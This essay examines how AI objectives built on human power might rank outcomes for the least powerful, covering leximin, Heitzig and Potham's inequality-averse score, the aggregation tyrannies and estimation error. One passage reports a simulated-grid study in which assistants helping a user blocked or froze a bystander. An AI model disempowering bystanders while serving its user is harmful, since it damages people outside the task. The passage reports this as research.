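An AI system has only estimates of people's power, so its designers might want it to treat very small differences as ties. This can make its rankings circular. Suppose it treats lowest levels within 0.01 bits of each other as equal and then compares the second-lowest. It ranks (1.000, 9) above (1.008, 5), and (1.008, 5) above (1.016, 2). But it ranks (1.016, 2) above (1.000, 9), because their lowest levels differ by more than 0.01. Rounding every level to the nearest hundredth before comparing avoids this problem,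 although two nearly equal levels can still round to different numbers.

No numerical score can represent leximin, and the proof is short. Suppose a function gave every two-person list a real number, with higher numbers for better lists. For any number t, leximin ranks (t, t + 2) above (t, t + 1), so there is a gap between their scores, and that gap contains a fraction. If s is greater than t, leximin ranks both lists built from s above both lists built from t, so their gaps don't overlap. Each t therefore has a different fraction in its gap. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the function can't exist.

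Because computers store numbers with limited precision, a single score can in principle reproduce leximin. If levels run from 0 to 10 bits in steps of 0.01, the weighted sum from the first section (weights 1, α, α² and so on) does so exactly once α is a little below 0.001. But with 100 people, the weight on the highest level is about 10⁻³⁰⁰. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding would erase the levels of everyone above roughly the fifth-lowest person. Sorting the lists and comparing them entry by entry avoids the problem, but it doesn't produce a single number to maximise.

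### Where a critic should object

The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle is weaker than Hammond equity. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) defines it as requiring x ≻ y whenever yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ, xᵢ + xⱼ = yᵢ + yⱼ, and everyone else is unaffected. The better-off person loses exactly as much as the worse-off person gains. Moving from (1, 5) to (2, 4) satisfies this condition, but moving to (2, 3) does not. Leximin and priority-weighted sums both obey the principle, so Pigou–Dalton, anonymity and strong Pareto together still allow many rules.

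A critic's best objection is that Hammond equity ignores the size of gains and losses. Anonymity, strong Pareto and transitivity are much harder to reject, and two other objections are too weak.

Hammond equity sometimes increases inequality. Bosmans and Ooghe point out that it favours (11, 11, 1000, 1000) over (10, 100, 1000, 1000), although the first list is more unequal by the Gini coefficient and several other standard measures. They then restrict the axiom to cases where one person is worst off and everyone else is at the same level, so that narrowing the gap clearly reduces inequality. Maximin still follows from the restricted axiom together with anonymity, continuity and weak Pareto. The restricted axiom still sets no limit on the ratio of losses to gains, so (1.01, 2, 2, 2) ranks at least as high as (1, 9, 9, 9).

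The other weak objection is that only deprived people should have this kind of priority. Bertil Tungodden limited it to people whose level is below some fixed fraction of the average, and d'Aspremont and Gevers report in their survey that leximin still follows. It follows because one very powerful person can raise the average enough to make almost anyone count as deprived. Suppose the fraction is a half, and compare (8, 9) with (8.1, 8.5). Nobody is deprived in either list. But (8, 100) is better than (8, 9) by strong Pareto, and in (8, 100) the first person is well below half the average of 54. So (8.05, 8.5) is at least as good as (8, 100) by the deprivation axiom, and (8.1, 8.5) is better than (8.05, 8.5) by strong Pareto. Therefore (8.1, 8.5) is better than (8, 9), as it is under leximin. The theorem fails if the median replaces the average, since nobody in the top half can be below the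 median.

Capping the ratio of loss to gain blocks the proof. Suppose we approve of raising a worse-off person at a better-off person's expense only when the loss is at most ten times the gain. The weighted sum with α = 0.1 never ranks such a change as worse, because each place in the order, from the worst-off up, counts ten times as much as the next. It also satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, but it violates separability, since an unaffected person's position in the order can change the weights on everyone else. A critic who wants to keep separability can use a priority-weighted sum, which satisfies Pigou–Dalton but not the stronger ten-to-one version.

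Hammond replied that his axiom is demanding only if differences in level can be compared between people, a point Bosmans and Ooghe repeat. If they can't be compared, it makes no sense to object that one person lost more than another gained. The argument for leximin is therefore much stronger if power has no meaningful unit.

It seems that we can sometimes compare gains and losses of power. In the move from (1, 9) to (1.01, 1.02), the loss is far larger than the gain whether we count bits or goals. A critic needs only a rough scale to recognise a grossly lopsided trade. How lopsided a trade must be to be unacceptable is a separate moral question about how to weigh priority for one person against losses to many.

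### Comparing sets of opportunities

A person's power is first described as a set of attainable goals, and the theorems apply only after a measure has turned each set into a number. Some economists work with the sets themselves. *A class of fair distribution rules à la Rawls and Sen* (Gotoh and Yoshihara 2003) proposed capability maximin rules for economies in which people work together and share the output. *Extended Social Ordering Functions for Rationalizing Fair Game Forms* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara 2004) defines such a rule. Each person's share of output and hours of work determine their capability set, which contains the combinations of health, participation in community life and other basic achievements they can attain. Society agrees on an ordering of these sets. Given how long everyone works, the rule distributes the output so that the lowest-ranked set is as high in the ordering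 as possible.

The original rules also had to respond to need. According to a review of *A class of fair distribution rules à la Rawls and Sen*, two solidarity conditions protect people from suffering unduly when they involuntarily lose working time or lose abilities in an accident.

The ordering J matters as much as the maximin step. Gotoh and colleagues adopt three axioms for it from Yongsheng Xu, who proved that any ordering satisfying them ranks each set by its single best element. One of the axioms, dominance, says that if a set is better than each of two others, it is also better than the two combined. Human power in bits violates dominance. A sure choice among three goals beats a sure choice between goals a and b, and also one between c and d, but it doesn't beat a sure choice among all four. An AI system that used Xu's axioms would therefore look for the person whose best attainable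 life is worst, while one that used human power would look for the person with the narrowest range of attainable goals.

Other rules start from what everyone has in common. In *Ranking Social Decisions Without Individual Preferences On The Basis Of Opportunities*, Iturbe Ormaetxe, Herrero Blanco and Nieto (1995) rank situations first by the size of the set of opportunities available to everybody. In *Ranking profiles of capability sets*, Permanyer (2008) extends the idea to what at least k people share, for every k up to the whole population.

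Sakamoto (2017), in *Characterizations of Social Choice Correspondences Based on Equality of Capabilities*, shows how far the approaches can diverge. In his example, three people divide 77 units of money, which they use to travel and to communicate with people who communicate only by speech. Person 1 has no disability. Person 2 has a hearing impairment that makes communication nine times as expensive, and person 3 has a visual impairment that makes travel nine times as expensive. One rule values each person's capability set by the best balance of travel and communication it allows, and gives everyone a set of equal value. It divides the money 11, 33 and 33. A rule that maximizes the set of options available to all three people can divide it 7, 35 and 35, which leaves person 1 with the least valuable set.

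Maximin over human power belongs with the equal-value approach because it compares how much each person can attain, not whether they can attain the same things. If Ana can reach any of three goals and Ben can reach any of three different ones, each has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of power. Maximin ranks this above a case where both can reach the same two goals and each has 1 bit. A shared-opportunity rule ranks the second case higher, since Ana and Ben have no goals in common in the first. For a freedom that everyone should have, such as being able to leave home or see a doctor, the shared-opportunity rule seems closer to what should be guaranteed.

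## How do existing human-power objectives for AI treat the least powerful?

The objective that comes closest to maximin or leximin is the one in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper. It gives less powerful people more weight but never absolute priority. If person h has I_h bits of power, the population's score at that moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h)

The sum runs over every person in the AI system's model of the world. A person with little power adds a large term, which lowers the score because of the minus sign. The inequality aversion ξ can be any positive number. A tiny gain in power counts twice as much for one person as for another who has 1/ξ bits more, so a one-bit difference doubles the weight at ξ = 1 and multiplies it by about 1,000 at ξ = 10. If there is only one person, P is ξ times that person's power.

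### The axioms that force the formula

No ranking satisfies anonymity, continuity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity together. Heitzig and Potham give up Hammond equity. They require their score P to depend only on people's levels of power, ignore who holds which level, satisfy separability, and be continuous and strictly increasing in each person's power. A theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu implies that any such score ranks situations by a sum f(I₁) + … + f(Iₙ), where f is continuous and strictly increasing. The plain sum has this form, with f(x) = x, so these requirements alone don't settle whether the least powerful get priority.

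The next axiom, disempowerment focus, requires that adding a person whose power grows without limit leave P unchanged. The function f must therefore approach zero as power rises, so each person contributes a negative amount that shrinks as they gain power. Heitzig and Potham suggest reading a negative P as aggregate disempowerment.

Delay invariance restricts the shape of f. Suppose everyone has to wait longer for every goal, so that discounting multiplies all their capabilities by the same factor. Everyone's power then falls by the same number of bits (two if the factor is 0.5 and ζ = 2), and the axiom requires the ranking of situations to stay the same. Only three kinds of function meet this requirement: a straight line, an exponential that rises ever faster, and −2^(−ξx), which rises ever more slowly towards zero.

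To single out the last of these functions, −2^(−ξx), Heitzig and Potham add one of two axioms about inequality, either the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle or limited trade-off. Limited trade-off says that some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to another who started out equally powerful. Neither axiom seems necessary, because −2^(−ξx) is the only one of the three functions that levels off, which disempowerment focus already requires. Someone who prefers the plain sum therefore has to reject disempowerment focus or delay invariance, as well as the inequality axioms. They have an obvious reason to reject disempowerment focus, since anyone who cares about total power will think that an extremely powerful newcomer adds a great deal.

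A final axiom concerns one person who acts in two worlds that don't affect each other. It requires the scores of the two worlds to be added together, which produces the logarithm in front of the sum. The logarithm doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had already proposed the same sum with less argument behind it. There the AI system's reward in each situation was

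−(Σ X_h^(−ξ))^η

where X_h = 2^(I_h) is the effective number of goals that person h can attain. Because X_h^(−ξ) equals 2^(−ξ·I_h), the two versions rank the same lists of power levels identically for any given ξ. The exponent η affects only trade-offs between earlier and later times. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham picked the exponential as a natural choice from the functions that economists commonly use, and they set ξ to 1. The 2026 paper derives the exponential from axioms and leaves ξ open.

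### How close the formula comes to maximin and leximin

As ξ grows, P/ξ approaches the lowest level of power. To see why, let m be the lowest level among n people. The sum contains the term 2^(−ξm), and none of its n terms is larger, so

2^(−ξm) ≤ Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h) ≤ n·2^(−ξm)

Taking −log₂ reverses the inequalities. Dividing by ξ, which doesn't affect the ranking, then gives

m − (log₂ n)/ξ ≤ P/ξ ≤ m

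The gap between the two bounds shrinks to nothing as ξ increases. For the four policies from the earlier example, P/ξ takes these values:

| ξ | A (1, 5, 5) | B (2, 2, 2) | C (1, 4, 9) | D (2, 2, 6) | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.170 | −1.170 | −0.004 | −0.340 | C, A, D, B |
| 1 | 0.830 | 0.415 | 0.825 | 0.956 | D, A, C, B |
| 2 | 0.994 | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.499 | D, B, A, C |
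| 10 | 1.000 | 1.842 | 1.000 | 1.900 | D, B, A, C |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | B and D tie, then A and C |

At ξ = 0.5, the order is the same as the plain sum's. At ξ = 1, the value from 2025, D comes first, as it does under leximin, but B comes last, even though its worst-off person has 2 bits and the worst-off person under A and C has only 1. B overtakes C at about ξ = 1.53 and A at about ξ = 1.55, where 3·2^(−2ξ) falls below 2^(−ξ) + 2·2^(−5ξ). Above that value, the order is the same as leximin's.

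This happens with any two lists that leximin ranks differently. Suppose both are sorted from lowest to highest, and at the first place where they differ, one has a bits and the other has b, with b greater than a. Once ξ exceeds (log₂ n)/(b − a), the term for a outweighs all the remaining terms in the other list combined, and P agrees with leximin. But b − a can be as small as we like, so no single value of ξ works for all lists.

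No other formula that satisfies the axioms could match maximin or leximin exactly, because one axiom requires P to be continuous and strictly increasing in each person's power. Maximin is not strictly increasing, since it ties B and D, and leximin is not continuous.

The advantage of giving up Hammond equity is that P ranks (1, 9) above (1.01, 1.02) unless ξ is above about 69. Hammond equity favours the move to (1.01, 1.02), even though one person gains only 0.01 and the other loses 7.98. The disadvantage is that P, unlike leximin, needs a meaningful unit of power. Measuring power in half-bits would double every number, which has the same effect as doubling ξ. Unlike many priority-weighted sums, P doesn't need a meaningful zero, because adding the same amount to everyone's level leaves its ranking unchanged.

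### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham describe ξ as governing how strongly the objective protects a person's last bit of choice. Suppose that k + 1 people have 1 bit each, a sure choice between two goals. One of them falls to 0 bits and so has no choice left, while the other k gain as much power as we like. Anyone else's power stays the same and can be ignored. Before the change, the sum is

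(k + 1)·2^(−ξ)

Afterwards the person at 0 bits contributes 2⁰ = 1, and each of the others contributes something small but positive, so the sum is greater than 1. If (k + 1)·2^(−ξ) is at most 1, the sum has gone up and P has gone down. Hence no gains to the k others can make up for the loss if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

This is Corollary 4.1 in the 2026 paper. At ξ = 1, the corollary covers only one other person. If two others each go from two sure goals to five, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so the objective favours taking away the first person's last choice. The corollary covers 1,023 others at ξ = 10 and 8,589,934,591 at ξ = 33, which is more than the world's population.

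Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much inequality aversion may look extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But the formula has two weaknesses as a way to protect those rights.

The corollary only applies to a fall all the way to 0 bits. For a fall of d bits, the condition is k ≤ 2^(ξd) − 1. Suppose everyone in a world of 8.3 billion people starts with 1 bit. One person drops to 0.01 bits, which is practically no choice, and everyone else rises to 2. At ξ = 33 the sum falls from about 0.97 to 0.80, so the change counts as an improvement under P. In a world of that size, fully protecting a person against a fall of even half a bit requires a ξ of about 66.

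The other weakness comes from delay invariance, which makes P treat the loss of any bit like the loss of a person's last bit. If everyone has 9 bits and one person falls to 8, from 512 sure goals to 256, the same condition applies. At ξ = 33, no gains to everyone else could make up for that loss, yet the person does not seem to have lost any minimal right. A designer who wants special protection for people with almost no choice needs a function that is steeper there than delay invariance allows.

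Small losses are much easier to offset. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, at ξ = 1, taking one option from a person who has many (say, 100) can be offset by giving two more to someone who has just as many, or five more to someone who has twice as many.

A large ξ also magnifies mistakes. At ξ = 33, underestimating someone's power by a tenth of a bit multiplies their weight by about 10.

### From the score to the AI system's choices

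Heitzig and Potham have the AI system choose at random, with higher-scoring options more likely, because its model may be wrong and the measure may miss something important about power. This can undo much of the priority for the worst-off. Suppose the system chooses once among A, B, C and D, with probabilities proportional to 2^(5P). The 5 is the degree of maximisation from the 2025 experiment, and the parameters for time and uncertainty are set to 1 for simplicity. At ξ = 1, the system chooses D 41% of the time, A 27%, C 26% and B 6%. It therefore leaves person 1 with a single bit more than half the time, although D has the best score. At ξ = 2 this happens only 5% of the time, because a larger ξ also spreads the scores further apart.

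How the system divides resources depends on how they affect people's power. Heitzig and Potham expect an equal split between two people if each unit of a resource adds the same number of bits of power. Money might work like this if people use it to pay others to make independent choices in their favour.

With increasing returns, the result can be very different. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people share one unit of a resource, and a share m gives a person m² bits. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, and at ξ = 1 the sum is 2·2^(−1/4), or about 1.68. Giving everything to one person leaves them with 1 bit and the other with 0, for a sum of 1.5. The system minimizes this sum, so it concentrates the resource, whereas maximin would split it equally. Under P, an equal split beats full concentration only when ξ is above about 3.5.

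P also pools people at each moment before the system adds up moments over time. The score is therefore the same whether two people take turns at the bottom or one of them is always there. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that can distinguish these cases by combining each person's power over their lifetime before comparing people. They chose to pool people first mostly for practical reasons. Doing so gives a score for humanity's present power, which can also serve as a reward for a learning system or as part of a constraint on an assistant with other aims.

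### What the experiments have tested

The only experiment in the two papers involves one person. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated human behind a locked door in a small grid, with a robot that could fetch the key. The human's goal could be to reach any of the open squares, and the robot first learned how the human would act for each possible goal. It then learned to increase the human's power, with ξ = 1, without ever finding out which square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

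This shows that rewarding goal-attainment power can produce useful help in a simple setting. It cannot test ways of aggregating power, because with only one person the sum, maximin, leximin and P all rank situations the same way.

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) introduced Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grids with a user and a bystander. Assistants trained to help the user, with no weight given to the bystander, often reduced the bystander's influence. They note that earlier work on assistants of this kind considered one person in isolation or treated other people as opponents.

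Yang and colleagues tested four objectives, including an estimate of the user's empowerment and a count of the squares the user could reach, on four hand-made grids. In one grid, the assistant blocked a hallway with a box and disempowered the bystander under all four objectives, so the problem doesn't depend on one measure of influence.

A larger experiment used 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. Walls, boxes, goals and starting positions varied, and the user and the bystander each planned a route to their own goal. The assistant learned by trial and error either to raise the user's empowerment over the next three moves or to help with a goal that it inferred. The bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in these shares of the layouts:

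| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure has a standard error of 2 to 5 percentage points, and the two objectives differ significantly only in the bottom two rows. A more capable assistant was not always worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. They also suggest an explanation for the contrast in the last row. The assistant that raised the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had little reason to stop them. The bystander's movements interfered with the assistant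 that pursued an inferred goal, and freezing the bystander removed that interference.

The joint objective from the first section adds the two people's empowerment with equal weights. It raised the bystander's influence in only about half of the layouts where the bystander had lost some, and doing so left the user worse off. Overall, the bystander also reached more goals under this objective. Yang and colleagues point out that with more bystanders, the assistant would need to know what actions each of them could take, which may be unrealistic.

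This experiment provides little evidence about giving priority to the less powerful, because an equal-weight sum counts a gain to the bystander the same whether the bystander has more or less influence than the user. Giving the bystander some weight evidently helps, but every rule that includes both people does that.

A maximin version would replace the sum with the smaller of the two people's empowerment. An assistant trained on it would help whoever had less influence, and might stop helping the user whenever the bystander had less. The user could lose more than under the sum, though two people who share a hallway might both benefit if the assistant kept it clear. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this version. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues model a single human. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), each agent maximises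 either its own empowerment or that of one other agent chosen in advance, rather than the lowest in the group.

The test would be easy to run because the code for Disempower-Grid is public and training one assistant in one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card. A more informative version would measure goal attainment as well as empowerment, include at least three people, and compare the sum, the minimum and P at several values of ξ on the same layouts.

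## Whom does the rule protect, and what can it cost everyone else?

Maximin and leximin protect a minimum level of power rather than a particular person. Every option open to an AI system leaves somebody with the least power, and m* is the highest of these minimum levels. Under either rule, everyone ends up with at least m*. No rule could guarantee everyone more, because every option leaves somebody at m* or below. If keeping things as they are is one of the options, m* is at least today's lowest level, so the system never leaves anyone with less power than the least powerful person has now.

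Suppose three people have (2, 10, 10) bits of power. The system rejects a change to (1.99, 30, 30), and it would reject the same 0.01-bit loss even if a billion people stood to gain. Under Heitzig and Potham's objective, by contrast, the inequality aversion needed to protect a person's last bit rises with the number of people who would gain.

The rule guarantees the other two people nothing above the first person's level. The system accepts (2.01, 2.02, 2.02), which leaves them with about four goals each instead of 1,024. It also accepts (9, 2.01, 10), in which person 2 drops almost to person 1's original level. Leximin makes the same choices as maximin here because the lowest levels differ. In a world of eight billion people, the choice between two options usually depends only on the lowest level under each.

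### A slight gain for one patient

The economist Kenneth Arrow raised this problem in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). He imagined medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces the rest of the population to poverty. Maximin seems to require a society to adopt them.

Harsanyi gave three cases in which he thought Rawls's principle favours the worse-off person. In the first, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. In the second, a society can spend a surplus either on advanced mathematics for an exceptionally gifted person or on training for someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces. In the third, a large society could slightly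 improve one disabled person's condition, but the treatment is so expensive that some of the society's most brilliant members would have to go without higher education.

The pneumonia case is weaker than it looks. One patient dies at once whichever way the doctor decides. If we compare only how the patients fare from now on, the worst outcome is the same under both options, so maximin ranks them equally, and leximin favours the healthy patient, who would gain a full life rather than a few months. Harsanyi's verdict follows only if we also count the patients' lives so far and the cancer patient's has been worse. The other two cases don't have this flaw, because the disabled person is worst off under both options.

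Rawls replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that he had not meant maximin for small-scale choices, such as how a doctor treats patients or a university its students. That may answer the pneumonia case, but Arrow's case and Harsanyi's expensive treatment are about how a whole society uses its resources. Rawls had also defended priority for the worst-off by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi found this forced. He argued that denying someone a resource they had no prior claim to does not use them as a means, and that if it did, putting their trivial need ahead of someone else's urgent one would use the other person even more.

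The same kind of case can easily be built for power. Suppose an AI system runs a city's public services. One resident is almost completely paralysed and, with an eye-tracking device, can reliably attain either of two goals, which amounts to 1 bit of power. A million other residents have 9 bits each. A vast engineering programme would give the paralysed resident a 10% chance of attaining a third goal. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, with ζ = 2 and no discounting, this would raise the resident's power to log₂ (1 + 1 + 0.1²) ≈ 1.007 bits. The programme would use so much money, electricity and skilled labour that everyone else would be left with three goals, or 1.58 bits. Maximin and leximin both favour the programme, even though a million people would lose more than 7 bits each and one person would gain 0.007. The system would then try to raise the 10% chance to 11%.

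A rule without absolute priority can still allow this. At ξ = 10, Heitzig and Potham's objective rules out the programme, but it would allow a less harmful one that left everyone else with 3.5 bits, or about 11 goals instead of 512. At ξ = 1, it rules out both.

### Two tyrannies

A low ξ has the opposite fault. At ξ = 1, taking away one person's last choice (from 1 bit to 0) counts as an improvement if 3,823 people who already have 9 bits gain a tenth of a bit each. Fleurbaey and Tungodden named both problems in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). Under the tyranny of aggregation, tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a much larger loss to the worst-off. Under the tyranny of non-aggregation, a tiny gain to the worst-off justifies substantial losses to any number of well-off people, as in the city. They proved that anyone who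 rejects the tyranny of aggregation and accepts one plausible condition about population size has to accept maximin, and therefore the tyranny of non-aggregation.

A later version by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, brings out the conflict. No ranking satisfies all four of these conditions:

- **Minimal non-aggregative priority.** For any gain to a worst-off person, there is some loss so small that the gain is worth imposing that loss on every best-off person, however many there are. The best-off must stay best off, and the person who gains must not catch up with them.
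- **Minimal aggregation.** A small enough loss to one person is worth accepting if everyone else gains enough.
- **Replication invariance.** If we copy everyone in both lists the same number of times, the ranking of the lists stays the same.
- **Acyclicity.** A series of improvements never leads back to its starting point.

Leximin violates minimal aggregation. The plain sum and priority-weighted sums violate minimal non-aggregative priority.

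To see why the four conflict, suppose we make two judgements. The first is that raising a worst-off person from 1 bit to 1.1 is worth 0.005 bits from each of the best-off, however many there are, as long as they keep at least 5 bits. The second is that (1, 10, 10, 10, 10) is better than (1.1, 5, 5, 5, 5), because four people gain 5 bits each and one loses only a tenth of a bit. Now take these steps:

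1. Copy (1, 10, 10, 10, 10) a thousand times, so that 1,000 people have 1 bit and 4,000 have 10.
2. Raise one of the 1,000 to 1.1 bits and lower all 4,000 to 9.995. This is an improvement by the first judgement.
3. Raise another of the 1,000 to 1.1 and lower the 4,000 to 9.99, which is again an improvement.
4. Carry on until all 1,000 have 1.1 bits. The 4,000 have now lost 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 bits each and are down to 5.
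5. The result is a thousand copies of (1.1, 5, 5, 5, 5). By the second judgement and replication invariance, going back to the starting point is an improvement too.

The 1,001 changes each count as an improvement, yet together they lead back to the starting point, which violates acyclicity. If 0.005 bits seems too much to ask, a smaller number leads to the same result through a longer chain. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the conflict remains even if the priority condition applies only when the worst-off are very badly off and the best-off are very well off.

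Most participants in a questionnaire study by Fleurbaey, Cowell and Tungodden, *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics*, rejected both tyrannies, so the conflict does not come only from theorists' tastes. The participants' answers don't settle which condition to drop.

Dropping acyclicity is the least attractive choice for an AI system. Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon suggested comparing options by the largest complaint any one person has against each. In a version that Fleurbaey and colleagues work through, a person's complaint against an option is the square root of what they would have got under the other option minus the square root of what they get under this one. This ranks (1, 1, 15) above (1, 0, 17), (1, 0, 17) above (0, 0, 25), and (0, 0, 25) above (1, 1, 15). A system that always moved to the better of two options could cycle through these three forever. Measuring complaints against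 the best each person could get under any available option removes the cycle, but then withdrawing an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others is right. Fleurbaey and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether that is acceptable.

Dropping replication invariance allows the weighted sum from the first section, with α = 0.5. This rule gives the lowest level more weight than all the others combined, so a gain to the worst-off person outweighs a loss of the same size to each of any number of other people, though much larger losses can outweigh it. But the rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), and doubling the population reverses the ranking, putting (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10). An AI system that used it could give different advice to a village and a country with the same distribution of power. Fleurbaey and colleagues acknowledge that inequality may be more alarming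 in a large population because more people suffer from it, but they find replication invariance compelling.

In very large populations, such weights bring back the tyranny of non-aggregation even when they fall slowly. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, considers a rule that takes the square root of everyone's level and gives each person 1% less weight than the person just below them. Anyone beyond about the thousandth place from the bottom gets almost no weight, so the rule ranks a million people at 100 above a population in which one person has 90, 999 people have 100 and the other 999,000 have 300.

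Sakamoto also derived leximin in a new way, which should worry critics of Hammond equity. Suppose that for every gain to a worse-off person, however small, there is some smaller loss that we would impose on any number of better-off people to secure it, provided they remain better off. This condition seems much milder than Hammond equity, since the losses can be as tiny as we like. Yet together with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance, it implies leximin for any fixed population, because enough tiny losses add up to a huge one, as in the chain above.

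For a middle position, it matters whether "enough people" means a number or a proportion. Sakamoto proved that if a fixed number of large gains can always justify a small loss to one person, the conflict remains even without replication invariance. If the gains must instead go to a fixed proportion of the population, the two concerns are compatible, and he constructs a rule that meets both by combining average wellbeing with people's shortfalls below a threshold. The relative weight of these two parts depends on population size, which seems acceptable for an AI system that serves one known population, but less so for one whose population changes.

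### How much of the total can maximin give up?

The examples so far were built to be extreme. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, asked how bad things can get in general. Their price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total that a fair rule gives up:

price = (highest total − total under the fair rule) / highest total

For maximin, they proved that with n people the price is at most

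1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

They assume that no level is negative and that each person would reach the same highest level if the system served only that person. They also assume that the system can mix any two options, for instance by spending half the day on each, and that each person's level under the mixture is the corresponding mixture of their levels under the two options.

| Number of people | Largest possible loss |
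|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

The bound has a short proof. Let everyone's highest level be 1, let S be the highest total, and let xᵢ be person i's level under the option that achieves it. Suppose the system spends a share t of its time on that option and a share t(1 − xᵢ) on serving each person i alone. Person i then has at least t·xᵢ + t(1 − xᵢ) = t. The shares have to add up to 1, so t + t(n − S) = 1, which gives t = 1/(n + 1 − S). Maximin leaves everyone with at least this much, so its total is at least n/(n + 1 − S). Dividing by S gives the share of the highest total that it keeps, which is at least

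n / (S(n + 1 − S))

This is smallest when S = (n + 1)/2, where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

One case that reaches the bound has 99 people who depend on one AI system. Fifty of them speak the same language, so the system can help them all at once. The other 49 each need separate help. Each person has 1 bit while the system is helping them and 0 otherwise. To maximise the sum, the system helps the fifty all day, for a total of 50 bits. Maximin divides the day into 50 equal parts, one for the group and one for each of the others. Everyone then averages 0.02 bits, for a total of 1.98, a loss of 96%. Slow users of a wireless network can use up shared time similarly.

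These figures are worst cases only when everyone's highest possible level of power is equal. The loss is zero when one option is best for everybody, but it can be larger when the highest levels differ. If serving only the first of two people would give them 10 bits and serving only the second would give them 1, maximin mixes the options until each has about 0.91 bits. The total then falls from 10 to 1.82, a loss of 82%. Someone who cares about the worst-off can fairly reply that the total was never the goal. But in the case of the 99, fifty people give up nearly all their power so that the rest can have 0.02 bits each, and it isn't obvious that so little power is worth having.

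### When the lowest estimate is an error

An AI system would have to estimate people's power, and the lowest of many estimates is probably too low. Suppose that person i's true level is xᵢ and the system's estimate is xᵢ + uᵢ, where the errors uᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let M be the size of the largest underestimate, the highest of the numbers −uᵢ. The lowest estimate can't be more than M below the lowest true level. For any s > 0, the average of M satisfies

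exp(s·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(sM)] ≤ Σ E[exp(−s·uᵢ)] = n·exp(s²σ²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of n positive numbers is no greater than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/s + sσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 ln n)/σ, so

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n)

On average, the lowest estimate is therefore at most σ√(2 ln n) below the true minimum. The gap comes close to this bound when very many people are near the bottom and their errors are independent. It is much smaller when one person is far below everyone else.

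Suppose a million people all have 5 bits and σ is half a bit. The bound is 2.63 bits, and the actual average gap is about 2.4. The system's lowest estimate is then around 2.6 bits, equivalent to a choice among six goals, when everyone actually has 32. Now suppose we add one person who really has only 4 bits. That person gets the lowest estimate only about 0.3% of the time. Otherwise, a maximin system directs its efforts at someone who has 5 bits like almost everyone else. The plain sum hardly has this problem, because independent errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of only about 0.0005 bits in the average.

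Statisticians often correct noisy estimates by pulling them towards the average. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this doesn't change whose is lowest, so the system still helps the wrong person. If some are less reliable, those move further, and the order can change. This stops the system from prioritising people merely because it has poor data on them. But data are also poor for people who have no phone, no paperwork and few contacts, and the correction would make them look average.

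### Can a softer rule keep the protection?

Rawls compared groups rather than individuals, which keeps a single bad estimate from setting the minimum. If σ is still half a bit and errors are independent, the average for a group of 10,000 people would be off by only about 0.005 bits. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, describes the maximin and leximin view in healthcare debates as only loosely Rawlsian, and Rawls's use of groups is one reason to agree. The medical cases count more against maximin over individuals than against Rawls.

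But averaging within groups also removes the protection for individuals. If the paralysed resident belongs to a group of 10,000 and loses their only bit, the group's average falls by only 0.0001 bits, and a gain of slightly more than one bit to anyone else in the group outweighs the loss. The outcome also depends on who draws the groups. If people with rare disabilities form their own group, it may be so small that the original problem returns.

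Rawls also expected a chain connection between positions, in which an inequality that raises the lowest position also raises those in between. He thought that competitive markets and fair opportunity would make extreme trade-offs unlikely, but he did not make the difference principle depend on this. Harsanyi himself granted that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism have similar practical implications in most everyday situations. Teaching children to read, for example, helps the least powerful and usually their employers and neighbours too.

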